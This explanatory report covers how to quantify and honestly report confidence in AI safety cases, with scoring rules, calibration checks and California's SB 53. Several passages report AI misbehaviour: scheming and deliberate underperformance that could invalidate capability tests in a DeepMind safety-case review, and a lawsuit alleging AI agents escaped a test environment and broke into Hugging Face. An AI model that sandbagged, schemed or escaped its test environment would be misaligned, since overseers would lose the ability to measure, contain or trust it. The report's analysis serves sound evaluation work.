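| Premise | Confidence |
|---|---|
| The long tasks were solvable and the grading was correct. | 98% |
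| The model tried to solve them. | 95% |
| Elicitation was adequate. | 75% |
| The tasks were no harder than attacks on real networks. | 60% |

The average confidence in the four premises is 82%, but the argument has at most a 60% chance of holding, because it fails if the last premise is false, and that premise has only a 60% chance of being true. If the premises are independent, the argument's chance of holding is only 42%. A weighted average, such as one that uses STREAM's ranking of evidence as the weights, could be just as misleading.

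Confidence grades expressed in words have the same problem. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), which sets out a method for building and checking safety cases, suggests that 15 to 25 claims with "high" confidence might together justify only "medium". If "high" means 97%, for instance, 20 independent claims have a 54% chance of all being true.

The 42% is the probability that the argument holds, which is different from the probability that its conclusion is true. The model may be unable to attack a defended network even if the tasks were a poor test of that, so the other 58% is not the probability that it can attack one.

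### Two rules for combining confidence

Barrett and colleagues applied Assurance 2.0 to a published safety case template for arguing that a model can't help people carry out cyberattacks. Nobody can test a model for kinds of attack that don't exist yet, so the template relies on monitoring after release to catch them.

The calculation covers a small part of the argument, which Barrett and colleagues expanded with invented details. The claim in this part is that the developer would detect a new kind of attack and take the model offline within seven days. This allows one day for detection, five for revising the safety case, and one for shutting the model down. Each of the three steps has a piece of evidence and an assumption about that evidence, such as that a successful shutdown drill represents a real emergency. These make six elements, and the seventh is the assumption that the steps follow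 each other without delay.

The product rule applies when the elements are independent, meaning that whether one holds tells you nothing about the others. If the first element holds with probability p₁, the second then holds in a share p₂ of those cases, so both hold with probability p₁ × p₂. Repeating this for n elements gives:

confidence in the conclusion = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

The sum-of-doubts rule starts from the chance that something goes wrong. The doubt about an element is 1 minus the confidence in it. The chance that at least one element fails can't exceed the sum of the doubts, because the sum counts any case in which two elements fail twice. Therefore:

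confidence in the conclusion ≥ 1 − (doubt₁ + doubt₂ + … + doubtₙ)

With seven equally certain elements, the two rules give:

| Confidence in each element | Product rule | Sum of doubts (minimum) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 48% | 30% |
| 95% | 70% | 65% |
| 99% | 93% | 93% |
| 99.3% | 95% | 95% |

Reaching 95% confidence overall therefore requires about 99.3% confidence in each element under either rule. Barrett and colleagues think this would be very hard, since some elements require judgements about the future, such as whether executives would shut down a model when doing so is costly. A full safety case has many more elements, and 95% may not be enough when the possible harm is severe.

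With their illustrative figures of 60% to 90%, the product rule gives 17% confidence in the conclusion. The doubts add up to 150%, so the other rule gives a minimum of zero, which is no use to a decision-maker.

### When elements share a weakness

Barrett and colleagues list independence as an assumption of the sum-of-doubts rule, but the minimum it gives is valid however the elements are related. For seven elements at 95% each, overall confidence equals that minimum, 65%, if no two can fail together, and is 95% if they always fail together. The true figure can be anywhere in that range.

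The steps in the shutdown plan are probably related, because the same people and budget may support all of them. Finishing one step early can also leave more time for another. If staff revise the safety case in three days, they can take three days to shut the model down and still meet the seven-day limit. The product rule doesn't account for either effect, so it may be too pessimistic.

Elicitation is the most important shared weakness in a capability evaluation. Suppose an evaluation makes seven claims, each with 95% confidence, that a model lacks some ability. Four of the five percentage points of doubt in each claim come from the possibility that the testers' tools were too weak for all seven tests. The chance that all seven claims hold is then 89%. Multiplying the seven confidences gives 70% because it counts the same elicitation failure seven times.

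The opposite mistake is to grade every test as if elicitation were certainly adequate and then multiply the grades, which leaves out the doubt about elicitation that the tests share. The evaluator can avoid both mistakes by grading elicitation separately and counting it once, as in the table of four premises.

### Several lines of evidence for one claim

So far, the conclusion has depended on every element holding. An evaluator may instead have two separate arguments for the same claim, either of which would be enough. Suppose each argument has an 80% chance of being sound. In one version of the example, the possible flaws in the two arguments are independent, and in the other, half of each argument's 20% chance of being unsound comes from the same possible elicitation failure.

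| | Independent doubts | Shared 10% chance of failed elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| Both arguments must be sound | 64% | 71% |
| One sound argument is enough | 96% | 89% |

A second argument raises confidence a great deal when its weaknesses differ from the first's. But if the arguments all share the same weakness, adding more of them cannot raise confidence above 90%. Because the shared weakness makes the two failures overlap, it raises confidence in the top row and lowers it in the bottom row.

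In the Assurance 2.0 method, a second result adds the most confidence when it would be surprising if the claim were false. Suppose an evaluator is 80% confident that a model lacks a capability, and then runs another test that any model without the capability would fail. If a model with the capability would also fail half the time, a failure raises confidence to 89%. If the new test is nearly the same as the last one, so that a capable model that failed the last test would fail this one 95% of the time, a failure raises confidence only to 81%.

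Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro argues that a model would need both great stealth and an awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend). Showing that Gemini lacks either one would therefore be enough, and DeepMind argues that it lacks at least one. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) points out that DeepMind had not proved that the model wasn't deliberately underperforming. Such underperformance could invalidate the tests of stealth and the tests of situational awareness at once.

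The reviewers also dispute the premise that severe harm requires great stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems without any stealth. If the premise is wrong, showing that Gemini lacks stealth doesn't establish that it is safe.

Barrett and colleagues left alternative arguments out of their calculation, but suggest studying them as a way to reach higher confidence. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who created Assurance 2.0, have since published a method that calculates confidence differently depending on how independent and diverse the supporting claims are (*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, 2025).

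### Language models as a panel of experts

Both rules need a probability for every element, and often there is no data to calculate one from. Other industries use the Delphi method, in which experts make separate estimates, see an anonymous summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. Barrett and colleagues had no access to human experts, so they used 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old OpenAI model, and assigned them 40 roles, such as economist or policy analyst.

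The copies answered for up to five rounds, stopping early if the standard deviation of their estimates fell below ten percentage points. The final average gave more weight to copies whose answers had varied less between rounds. This makes the result more stable, but a copy whose answers never change isn't necessarily more accurate.

To validate the procedure, Barrett and colleagues gave the panel 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The questions were posted after the model's training data ended, and their answers were known by the time of the test. The panel's probabilities were better calibrated than those of the site's human forecasters, some of whom had over six months' more information. The panel tended to be wrong more often when the copies disagreed more, though this result narrowly missed statistical significance at the usual threshold.

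This is encouraging but limited evidence. The panel gave fewer extreme probabilities than the humans did, and cautious forecasts can be well calibrated without much skill. The questions also weren't about AI safety cases.

The panel then estimated the probability that each of eight defeaters in the template was justified. A defeater is a specific doubt about an argument, such as that serious attacks may stay undisclosed. Seven of the estimates fell between 62% and 73%, which is too close together to help a developer much in deciding which doubt matters most. The eighth estimate was 19%, for the doubt that a model might scheme to get past fine-tuning. Ten repetitions gave similar answers, so the procedure is repeatable, but nobody knows whether the answers are right.

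Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, tested newer models on questions closer to AI evaluation. Panels of five predicted an AI agent's success rate on a cybersecurity benchmark from the results of other agents. With GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the panels were off by an average of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 for predicting the other agents' average. The panels therefore had skill, at least on questions with known answers.

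The panelists' stated uncertainty was less reliable. The ranges they considered plausible contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. In another test, estimates from the same model in different roles ended up only 0.5 points apart after discussion, while estimates from different models in the same role were still 4.4 points apart. Fifty copies of one model may therefore be closer to one independent opinion than to 50. Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty by the spread of first-round estimates and the disagreement between models.

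*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) compares a language-model panel with human experts on the risk of ransomware. The panel's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average, but they varied less between members than the experts' did. The panel also sometimes estimated that a model able to solve harder tasks would help attackers less, which makes little sense.

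Barrett and colleagues expect that developers will need human experts for now, perhaps with help from language models. The models have the advantage that they can easily explain every estimate. When Lorenz and Fritz's panels gave strangely low figures for ransom payments, the written reasoning showed that most panelists had included victims who paid nothing in their averages. Clarifying the question largely fixed the problem.

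### Which weakness to repair first

Defeaters can challenge an argument in three ways. In the invented report, a critic could rebut the defended-network claim by getting the model to break into such a network. A critic could also undermine the evidence by showing that the grader had rejected a correct solution, or undercut the inference by showing that many real networks are easier targets than the test tasks.

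Under Assurance 2.0, an unresolved defeater leaves the conclusion unsupported, however high the calculated confidence. Barrett and colleagues would start with defeaters that threaten the logic of the argument, followed by those that might force the largest changes to the system or the safety case. They rank the rest with a score:

priority = (probability that the doubt is justified + gain in overall confidence if it is refuted) ÷ effort to investigate it

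Developers can give each term a different weight. In the shutdown example, where all the inputs are invented, the first defeater is that past attacks have gone undetected for weeks. Its probability is 0.75, the effort to investigate it is 0.6, and refuting it would raise overall confidence from 17% to 25%, so its priority is (0.75 + 0.08) ÷ 0.6, or 1.38. The second defeater is that managers under pressure might ignore the shutdown procedure. Its priority is 0.85, because it is less probable and harder to investigate, and refuting it would raise confidence less.

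With equal weights, the gain hardly affects the ranking, because 0.08 is much smaller than 0.75. A developer could therefore investigate a likely but trivial doubt first. Barrett and colleagues recommend checking how much the ranking changes with the weights.

If confidence that the tasks are no harder than real attacks rose from 60% to 80%, overall confidence in the defended-network claim would rise from 42% to 56%. A 20-point rise in confidence in the elicitation would bring it to 53%, while complete certainty about the tasks and grading would add less than one point. The developer should probably test the model on realistic copies of company networks first, unless improving elicitation is much cheaper.

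Instead of using probabilities, a developer can report how many defeaters (doubts about the argument) it has resolved, such as "six out of eight". *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes this approach and notes that it doesn't define how much each resolved doubt should increase confidence. A developer could also improve the ratio by listing and resolving trivial doubts.

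### Whether the number is worth producing

Many safety practitioners distrust numerical confidence. Of the 19 interviewed in that study, 13 had a negative view of quantitative methods and only one had a positive view. *Defeater Cards* (2026), a proposal for documenting doubts, warns that developers can manipulate confidence figures to create an illusion of rigor.

Barrett and colleagues partly agree. They found the overall figure hard to justify because it depends on subjective inputs and on assumptions about how the elements are related. The rules also put thorough arguments at a disadvantage, since every extra premise with any doubt lowers the result. Bloomfield and Rushby allow manual adjustments to correct for this, but those are subjective too. Both groups would use the numbers mainly to compare versions of an argument.

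But they also believe that assessing confidence improves a safety case, because developers have to write down their assumptions and look for doubts. The DeepMind review offers some support, since two reviewers who weighed the evidence formally found the process valuable but its outputs "not directly useful". The team published no point estimates, partly because the pieces of evidence overlapped.

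Both accounts come from people describing their own work, and neither compares it with a similar review that used no numbers. A careful list of defeaters might provide much of the same benefit. Still, the arithmetic can reveal a problem that is easy to miss in a verbal account, since few readers would guess that seven premises at 95% may give only 70% overall.

For the invented report, the most defensible estimate is that the defended-network argument has between a 28% and a 60% chance of holding, depending on how the doubts about its four premises are related. The developer could publish that range and name the comparison with real networks as the weakest premise. If the release verdict depends on this argument alone, the developer can't justify more confidence in the verdict than in the argument. Justifying more would require separate evidence, such as tests of safeguards that would still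 work if the model turned out to be capable.

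## Honesty, accuracy and the incentive to misreport

Every calculation about the defended-network claim starts from probabilities that the developer supplied. If the developer wrote 75% for adequate elicitation but privately believed 50%, the argument's chance of holding would be 28% instead of 42%, assuming independent premises. Outsiders couldn't detect the misreport from the arithmetic. Readers therefore need to know whether evaluators have good reason to write what they believe.

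### Honesty, accuracy and usefulness

Weather forecasters have the same problem. Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, distinguished three ways a forecast can be good. Consistency is how closely the forecast matches the forecaster's own judgement, quality is how closely it matches the weather that follows, and value is how much it benefits people who use it to make decisions.

In the same way, a confidence statement is honest if it matches what the evaluator believes, even if that belief is wrong. The belief is accurate if it matches the world, and the statement is useful if it helps someone make a better decision. Honesty is entirely under the evaluator's control but very hard for anyone else to check. Brooks and Doswell (1996) applied Murphy's scheme to a set of weather forecasts and wrote that they could say nothing about consistency.

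Suppose an evaluator is 95% sure of each of 20 elicitation claims and writes 95% for each, but outside teams later confirm only 14 of them. This evaluator is honest but badly overconfident. They need feedback on their past statements rather than stronger incentives to be truthful, because they already write what they believe.

Suppose another evaluator thinks there is a 40% chance that a model can't attack a defended network, but writes 95% to please the developer. Later tests show that the model can't do it. The statement was dishonest, yet it looks better in hindsight than an honest 40% would have. Readers can't tell this evaluator from one with excellent judgement by looking at a single outcome.

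Dishonesty can cancel out overconfidence. If the first evaluator had lowered every 95% to 70% to avoid blame, the statements would have matched the 14 confirmed claims exactly. Murphy showed by example that consistency directly affects both quality and value. In this unusual case, misreporting improves the quality, but readers couldn't rely on that improvement because the evaluator might adjust the next set of figures by a different amount or in the other direction.

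More accurate statements aren't always more useful. Suppose a company delays a release whenever the stated probability of a dangerous capability exceeds 10%. Writing 90% when the accurate figure is 30% doesn't change the decision, but writing 8% when the accurate figure is 12% means the rule no longer delays the release.

### Who gains from misreporting

A developer usually gains by overstating its confidence that a dangerous capability is absent, because it can then release the model sooner and with fewer safeguards. Staufer and colleagues note that companies under evaluation, in AI and other fields, have strong incentives to game audits and influence the reporting. A company can overstate its confidence without anyone lying. If ten staff members give probabilities between 50% and 90% that the capability is absent, and the company publishes only the 90%, the report misrepresents what the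 staff as a whole believed.

An outside evaluator may worry that an unhappy client will hire someone else next time. The AI Evaluator Forum wants evaluators to refuse payment that depends on their findings, but an evaluator on a fixed fee can still hope for another contract. Readers have had little information to judge this by. Of the 20 evaluation reports that Staufer and colleagues scored, only three earned any credit for describing who selected and paid the evaluators, and developers wrote all three. The reports by METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute earned none, though these evaluators may have had no conflict of interest and not mentioned it.

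Any evaluator, paid or not, also has a reason to mark too many claims "low confidence", because the label gives fair warning if a claim proves false and rarely draws complaints if it proves true. Marking every element of a report this way protects its author but leaves readers worse off. Vague wording such as "cannot rule out" offers similar protection, since almost no outcome could contradict it.

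### Scoring rules that reward honesty

One remedy is to score confidence statements against later outcomes and make the evaluator's reputation or future work depend on the score. But some scoring formulas encourage people to exaggerate.

Suppose an evaluator believes a claim has a 70% chance of being true. A simple penalty is the absolute error, which is the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if true, 0 if false). If the evaluator states 70%, the penalty has a 70% chance of being 0.3 and a 30% chance of being 0.7, for an average of 0.42. If the evaluator states 100%, the penalty has a 70% chance of being 0 and a 30% chance of being 1, for an average of 0.30. An evaluator who wants a low penalty should therefore claim to be certain.

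| Stated probability | Expected absolute error | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| 80% | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| 90% | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The expected squared error is smallest when the evaluator reports 70%, their true belief. Squared error is a proper scoring rule, a way of scoring probabilities that gives the best expected score for stating one's true belief.

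The proof is short. Let q be the belief and p the stated probability. The evaluator expects a penalty of (1 − p)² with probability q and a penalty of p² with probability 1 − q. Together these give:

expected penalty = q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term, q(1 − q), doesn't depend on what the evaluator states. The term (p − q)² is zero if the evaluator states their actual belief, q, and positive otherwise, so any misstatement raises the expected penalty. With the absolute error, the expected penalty is q + (1 − 2q)p, which is a straight line in p. The evaluator therefore minimizes it by stating 100% for any belief above 50% and 0% for any belief below 50%.

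*Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable* (Jolliffe and Stephenson, 2008) proves the same results with calculus. It also discusses the logarithmic score, another proper rule, whose penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Anyone who states 100% and is wrong gets an infinite penalty. This strongly discourages false certainty, but a single such mistake also makes the evaluator's average score meaningless.

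Scores from a proper scoring rule don't show whether an evaluator is lying or overconfident. If claims of a certain kind prove true 70% of the time, an evaluator who always states 95% for them, whether or not they believe it, has an average squared error of 0.27. Stating 70% would reduce it to 0.21.

### How skill scores can reward misstatement

An evaluator can get a low squared error just by making easy claims, so a reviewer might prefer to reward skill, meaning improvement over a baseline. Rewarding skill can bring back the incentive to misreport. Murphy showed in 1973 that two skill scores based on the squared error, one for individual forecasts and one for collections of forecasts, are not proper.

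Suppose the baseline forecast is always 20%. Its squared error is 0.64 when a claim is true and 0.04 when it is false. If the reviewer divides the evaluator's squared error on each claim by the baseline's, an error on a false claim counts 16 times as much as an equal error on a true one. An evaluator who thinks a claim is 70% likely to be true then gets the best expected score by stating 13%.

Scoring a whole collection of forecasts at once weakens the incentive to misreport. Murphy found that it generally encourages only modest misstatement, and that the score is almost proper for collections of at least 100 forecasts, though few AI evaluations could supply that many. Jolliffe and Stephenson point out that a better solution is to calculate the baseline's error from other data, so that it is a constant. For example, if a reviewer announced a baseline error of 0.16 before the evaluation began,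 dividing by that number would leave the incentive to be honest intact.

Jolliffe and Stephenson prove, for a wide class of scores, that no proper score can give all uninformative forecasters the same expected result. If 20% of claims prove true, an evaluator who always states 20% has an average squared error of 0.16, and one who always states 50% has an average of 0.25, although neither can tell true claims from false ones. Despite this drawback, Jolliffe and Stephenson consider it more important for a score to be proper than to treat such forecasters equally. They suggest judging forecasters against the best score possible without skill.

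### What a flag should cost

Flags can undo the incentive to be honest if reviewers leave flagged elements out of the score. A flag is then an abstention, and the evaluator will use it whenever it costs less than a statement would. An honest statement has an expected squared error of q(1 − q), so the cost of a flag determines which beliefs are worth flagging:

| Cost of a flag | Beliefs worth flagging |
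|---|---|
| 0 | All except complete certainty |
| 0.09 | Between 10% and 90% |
| 0.16 | Between 20% and 80% |
| 0.21 | Between 30% and 70% |
| 0.25 or more | None |

If a flag carries a penalty of 0.16, an evaluator who is 70% confident in an element should flag it, because stating it would carry an expected penalty of 0.21. At 90% confidence, the expected penalty of stating it falls to 0.09, so the evaluator should state it. Nobody currently appears to penalize AI evaluators for flags, so they have a strong incentive to flag liberally.

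A fixed penalty for flagging leads evaluators to flag whatever they are unsure about, which isn't the same as low skill. Suppose 20% of models have a capability, and a test raises the evaluator's probability for one model to 50%. The test was informative, but with a penalty of 0.16 the evaluator would still flag that estimate.

It would be better to score an element with a low-skill flag as if the evaluator had stated the baseline probability, here 20%. By the formula in the proof, an evaluator with belief q then expects a penalty (q − 0.2)² larger for flagging than for stating q. The difference is zero for a belief of 20% and 0.09 for a belief of 50%. If the evaluator considers the effort of working out a probability equivalent to a penalty of 0.01, they will flag beliefs between 10% and 30% and state the rest. The reviewer would have to set the baseline in advance, because otherwise the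 evaluator could choose one that reduced the penalty for flagging.

### Why scoring may not be enough

Honesty gives the best score on average, but an evaluation may have only a few elements with outcomes. Suppose an evaluator believes each of five unrelated claims with 70% confidence. Stating 80% for all five would still give a better score than honesty 53% of the time. With 100 such claims, it would do so only 11% of the time.

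Other evaluators may understate their confidence. According to a guide on the website of CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, forecasters can reduce the risk of a very bad score by avoiding extreme probabilities, even when the penalty is the squared error. An evaluator who believes 95% but states 80% reduces the worst possible penalty from 0.90 to 0.64 and raises the expected penalty only from 0.05 to 0.07. Someone who expects one embarrassing mistake to end their career might well accept that trade.

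The penalty for a bad score may also be trivial compared with the developer's other incentives. Suppose each full point of squared error costs a developer $1 million in damage to its reputation. Stating 100% instead of an honest 70% adds 0.09 points to the expected penalty, or $90,000. If the false certainty lets the developer release a model one week earlier, and that week is worth $10 million, the developer gains by misreporting. A much harsher penalty could change this, but it would probably be easier to have people who gain nothing from the release write the confidence statements.

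The proof also assumes that evaluators can't influence outcomes, but developers often can. The developer in the invented report could state 100% instead of 60% for its six-month prediction, then perhaps make the prediction come true by spending enough on one very long task. It could also protect a doubtful elicitation claim by refusing outsiders the access needed to test it. Someone other than the developer should therefore choose which elements to check.

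An honest warning can also look wrong because the developer acted on it. If an evaluator gives an 80% chance that a model can break into company networks, the developer may retrain the model before anyone checks whether it can. The evaluator would then look wrong if the retrained model failed a later test, so reviewers should score the warning only against the version it described.

### California's duty of truthfulness

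Legal penalties can also discourage misreporting. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 2026, applies to developers of the most advanced models. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, these developers must not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also not make such statements about whether they follow their own published safety framework.

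The duty covers only part of a capability evaluation. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack the model carries out without human supervision. A false claim about ordinary programming ability would normally fall outside the duty. So would anything an independent evaluator writes in its own report, because the duty applies only to developers.

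The law exempts statements that a developer made in good faith, which is close to honesty, if they were also reasonable under the circumstances. A developer who sincerely believes that a model is harmless after five failed attacks is acting in good faith, but a court might still find the belief unreasonable.

The opposite case is harder. Suppose a developer privately doubts that its model is safe, claims that it is, and turns out to be right. The safety claim was true, but if the developer also wrote "we have high confidence", that statement was false when written. Whether a court would agree is uncertain, but an explicit confidence statement at least gives the court something to compare with the developer's internal records.

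Those records matter because the dispute is about what people privately believed. Developers may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets or public safety, but they must describe what they removed and why, and keep the unredacted versions for five years. The law also protects employees whose job is to manage critical safety risks if they report a suspected violation to the Attorney General. These employees are among the few who would know if a published figure differed from what the staff believed.

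Only the Attorney General can sue for a civil penalty, and only developers above the revenue threshold can incur one. The maximum is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of such a developer's annual revenue. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) records that an earlier version set the maximum at $10 million, had no good-faith exemption and required independent audits from 2030. Legislators changed all three to address objections from the bill's opponents.

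There is a good case for the exemption. Without it, a developer could owe $1 million for an honest estimate that proved wrong, so its lawyers would advise it to publish as few estimates as possible. Even with the exemption, vague statements are safer than precise ones. The law does require large developers to summarise their catastrophic risk assessments and the results when they release a new model, but not to state how confident they are.

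New York and Illinois have also passed laws on transparency and safety frameworks for advanced AI. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares these laws with California's.

California is already using older laws against statements about AI safety. On 16 November 2026 it sued OpenAI over the July cyberattack in which the company's AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. It alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight, while ignoring or missing signs that agents had already escaped. The state wants $2,500 per violation from each defendant, court orders, and the surrender of any profits from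 the alleged violations.

No court has ruled on these allegations. An OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appears to single out the company for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that OpenAI has since published detailed technical and independent reports.

According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If this is correct, the public would have badly underestimated how often the tests went wrong, even if all 27 disclosures were accurate.

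## Checking confidence statements against later outcomes

In its lawsuit, California is comparing OpenAI's assurances about its tests with what happened during them. A reviewer can do something similar with an evaluator's confidence statements, provided that something eventually settles whether each element was right. Several kinds of outcome can do this, and they settle different parts of an evaluation:

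| Outcome | What it could settle in the invented report | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Independent rerun | Whether the model solves about 83 of the 100 short tasks | Errors that both teams share, such as a wrong answer key |
| Item audit | Whether the tasks are solvable and the grading is correct | Whether the tasks resemble real attacks |
| Stronger elicitation after release | Whether the testers' prompts and tools were adequate, if outsiders do much better | Whether they were adequate, if outsiders do no better |
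| Field trial | Whether the model can break into realistic copies of company networks | Whether the result applies to other networks and attackers |
| Incident | Whether an attacker has used the model to cause real harm | How many attempts failed without anyone noticing |

The six-month prediction is easier to settle than any of these claims, because the developer only has to run its next model on the five very long tasks.

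Even a rerun needs a rule for what counts as agreement. If a second team tests the same model on 100 new tasks of the same kind, both scores have a sampling error of about 0.038, so the difference between them has an error of √2 × 0.038, or 0.053. The second score could then be anywhere from 73% to 93% and still be consistent with the first. If the second team reuses the original 100 tasks and gets 75%, different settings or grading are a more likely explanation, because both scores come from the same tasks. The evaluator should write down the allowed difference before the rerun.

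Reruns are also rare, and a later team may be unable to do one if the developer has withdrawn that version of the model.

### Claims of absence

A claim that a model can't do something usually stays unsettled until someone shows that it can, which distorts the evaluator's record. Suppose an evaluator makes 100 such claims, each with 90% confidence, and 90 of them are true. Over the next two years, attackers and researchers disprove six of the ten false claims, thorough follow-up studies confirm nine of the true ones, and the rest remain unsettled. Only 60% of the settled claims are then true, compared with 90% of all the claims.

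A reviewer who looks only at the 15 settled claims finds that nine held, or 60%, so the evaluator looks badly overconfident despite being perfectly calibrated. If the reviewer instead counts every unrefuted claim as true, 94% appear to have held, and the evaluator looks slightly too cautious. A similar problem in medical research, called verification bias, occurs when doctors give the definitive test mainly to patients whose first test was positive.

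The reviewer could correct the counts if they knew how often false claims and true claims each get settled. In this example, 60% of false claims are shown to be false and 10% of true claims are confirmed, so the reviewer could divide the 6 claims shown to be false by 0.6 and the 9 confirmed claims by 0.1 to recover the totals of 10 false and 90 true claims. In practice, nobody knows the rate for false claims, because nobody can count the capabilities that remain undiscovered.

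A better approach is to draw a random sample of claims when the evaluator publishes them and test each with equal effort. The evaluator can help by making claims that can be shown true or false by a set date. "The model cannot attack a defended network" may never be settled, but "An outside team with 200 hours and full access will not get the model to break into our test network by the end of June" will be settled by then. The narrower claim is less informative about attackers with more time.

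### A worked calibration check

Suppose a reviewer has collected 100 settled elements from one evaluator, who used only two levels of confidence:

| Stated confidence | Elements | Number that held | Share that held |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 45 | 75% |
| 60% | 40 | 24 | 60% |

The evaluator was well calibrated at 60% but overconfident at 90%. The mean squared error, the proper scoring rule from the previous section, is 0.222. The reviewer can split it into three terms:

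squared error = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Uncertainty depends only on how many elements held, which was 69 of 100. It equals 0.69 × 0.31, or 0.2139, which is the error someone would get by stating 69% confidence every time.

Reliability measures miscalibration, so despite its name, a lower figure is better. For each confidence level, the reviewer squares the difference between the stated confidence and the share of elements that held, then averages the squares, weighting each by the number of elements at that level. This gives 0.6 × (0.90 − 0.75)² + 0.4 × (0.60 − 0.60)², or 0.0135.

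Resolution measures how well the evaluator separated the elements that held from those that didn't. The calculation is the same, except that it compares the share that held at each level with the overall 69%. This gives 0.6 × (0.75 − 0.69)² + 0.4 × (0.60 − 0.69)², or 0.0054. The total is 0.0135 − 0.0054 + 0.2139 = 0.222.

The evaluator's skill is 1 − 0.222/0.2139, or about −0.04. This is slightly worse than giving 69% for everything, though nobody could have known the 69% beforehand. Correcting the evaluator's overconfidence by stating 75% instead of 90% would have reduced the reliability term to zero, but raised their skill to only 0.03. They also need to get better at telling strong elements from weak ones, which lowering all their figures wouldn't achieve.

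### What miscalibration reveals about honesty

The 75% can't show whether the evaluator believed the 90% or exaggerated on purpose, but a reviewer can look for patterns. Suppose 30 of the 60 elements at 90% supported releasing a model and 30 had no bearing on the release. If 18 of the supporting elements and 27 of the neutral ones held, the evaluator was overconfident only where the developer stood to gain. This would be a good reason to look more closely, but it wouldn't prove dishonesty, because staff who want to release a model can talk themselves into believing it is safe. Elements that support a release are also often claims of absence, which tend to be settled only when they fail, so even a well-calibrated evaluator might show this pattern.

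Good calibration doesn't prove honesty either. An evaluator who privately believed some elements were 95% certain and others 40% could write 69% for all of them and have a perfect reliability score. The resolution would be zero, so the reviewer would know that the statements were useless, but not whether the evaluator had withheld their actual beliefs.

### How many outcomes a check needs

Most evaluations would supply far fewer than 100 settled elements. Suppose a reviewer has 20 elements stated at 90% confidence. On average 18 should hold, and the reviewer treats 15 or fewer as a failure. An evaluator whose claims really hold 90% of the time would fail this check 4% of the time, but an overconfident evaluator whose claims hold only 75% of the time would still pass it 41% of the time.

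Pooling elements from several reports helps:

| Elements stated at 90% | Result treated as a failure | Chance of failing if 90% really hold | Chance of failing if 75% really hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 or fewer hold | 4% | 59% |
| 60 | 49 or fewer hold | 3% | 91% |

In the worked example, 45 of 60 claims held. An evaluator whose claims hold 90% of the time would get a result this low less than once in 1,000 times, so the overconfidence looks well established.

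These figures assume independent elements, but those from the same report often share a weakness such as poor elicitation. Survey statisticians correct for a similar problem with this formula:

effective number = number of elements ÷ (1 + (m − 1)r)

Here m is the number of elements per report, and r is the correlation between two elements in the same report, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always hold or fail together. With a correlation of 0.2, 60 elements from three reports give as much information as about 12 independent ones, while two elements from each of 30 reports give as much as 50. A reviewer with limited time should therefore check a few elements in many reports rather than every element in a few.

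The reviewer also has to decide whose reports to pool. Combining reports from several companies tells the reviewer about the field as a whole, but a careful company's good results can hide a careless company's poor ones. Combining different kinds of element has the same drawback, since many easily confirmed scores could hide poor judgement about elicitation. Partial pooling, which Luettgau and colleagues use for test scores, would be a reasonable compromise between judging each company alone and judging them all together.

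Pooling works only if the same words mean the same thing in every report. If one company uses "high confidence" for 80% and another for 95%, a reviewer can't tell whether a record of 85% correct is good or bad.

### Track records in weather, intelligence and medicine

Weather forecasters have the best conditions for learning calibration because they find out the next day whether it rained. The US National Weather Service has issued rain probabilities to the public since 1965, according to *The Use of Credible Intervals in Temperature Forecasting*. Murphy and Winkler (1973) describe three experiments at four of its offices in *Subjective Probability Forecasting in the Real World*. In one, forecasters gave a temperature range and the probability that the temperature would fall inside it. In *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, Murphy and Winkler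 (1977) concluded from routine forecasts and experiments that forecasters can state such probabilities reliably.

Intelligence analysts may be a closer comparison for AI evaluators, who make fewer predictions and wait longer for outcomes. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, examined 1,514 forecasts by 15 Canadian government analysts covering the Middle East and Africa between 2005 and 2011. The analysts gave numerical probabilities in internal versions of their reports but not in the finished ones. Two experts from outside the analysts' division then judged what had happened.

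The forecasts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases. The same decomposition shows how the analysts differ from the invented evaluator:

| | Invented evaluator | Canadian analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability (lower is better) | 0.0135 | 0.016 |
| Resolution (higher is better) | 0.0054 | 0.182 |
| Uncertainty | 0.2139 | 0.240 |
| Squared error | 0.222 | 0.074 |
| Skill | −0.04 | 0.69 |

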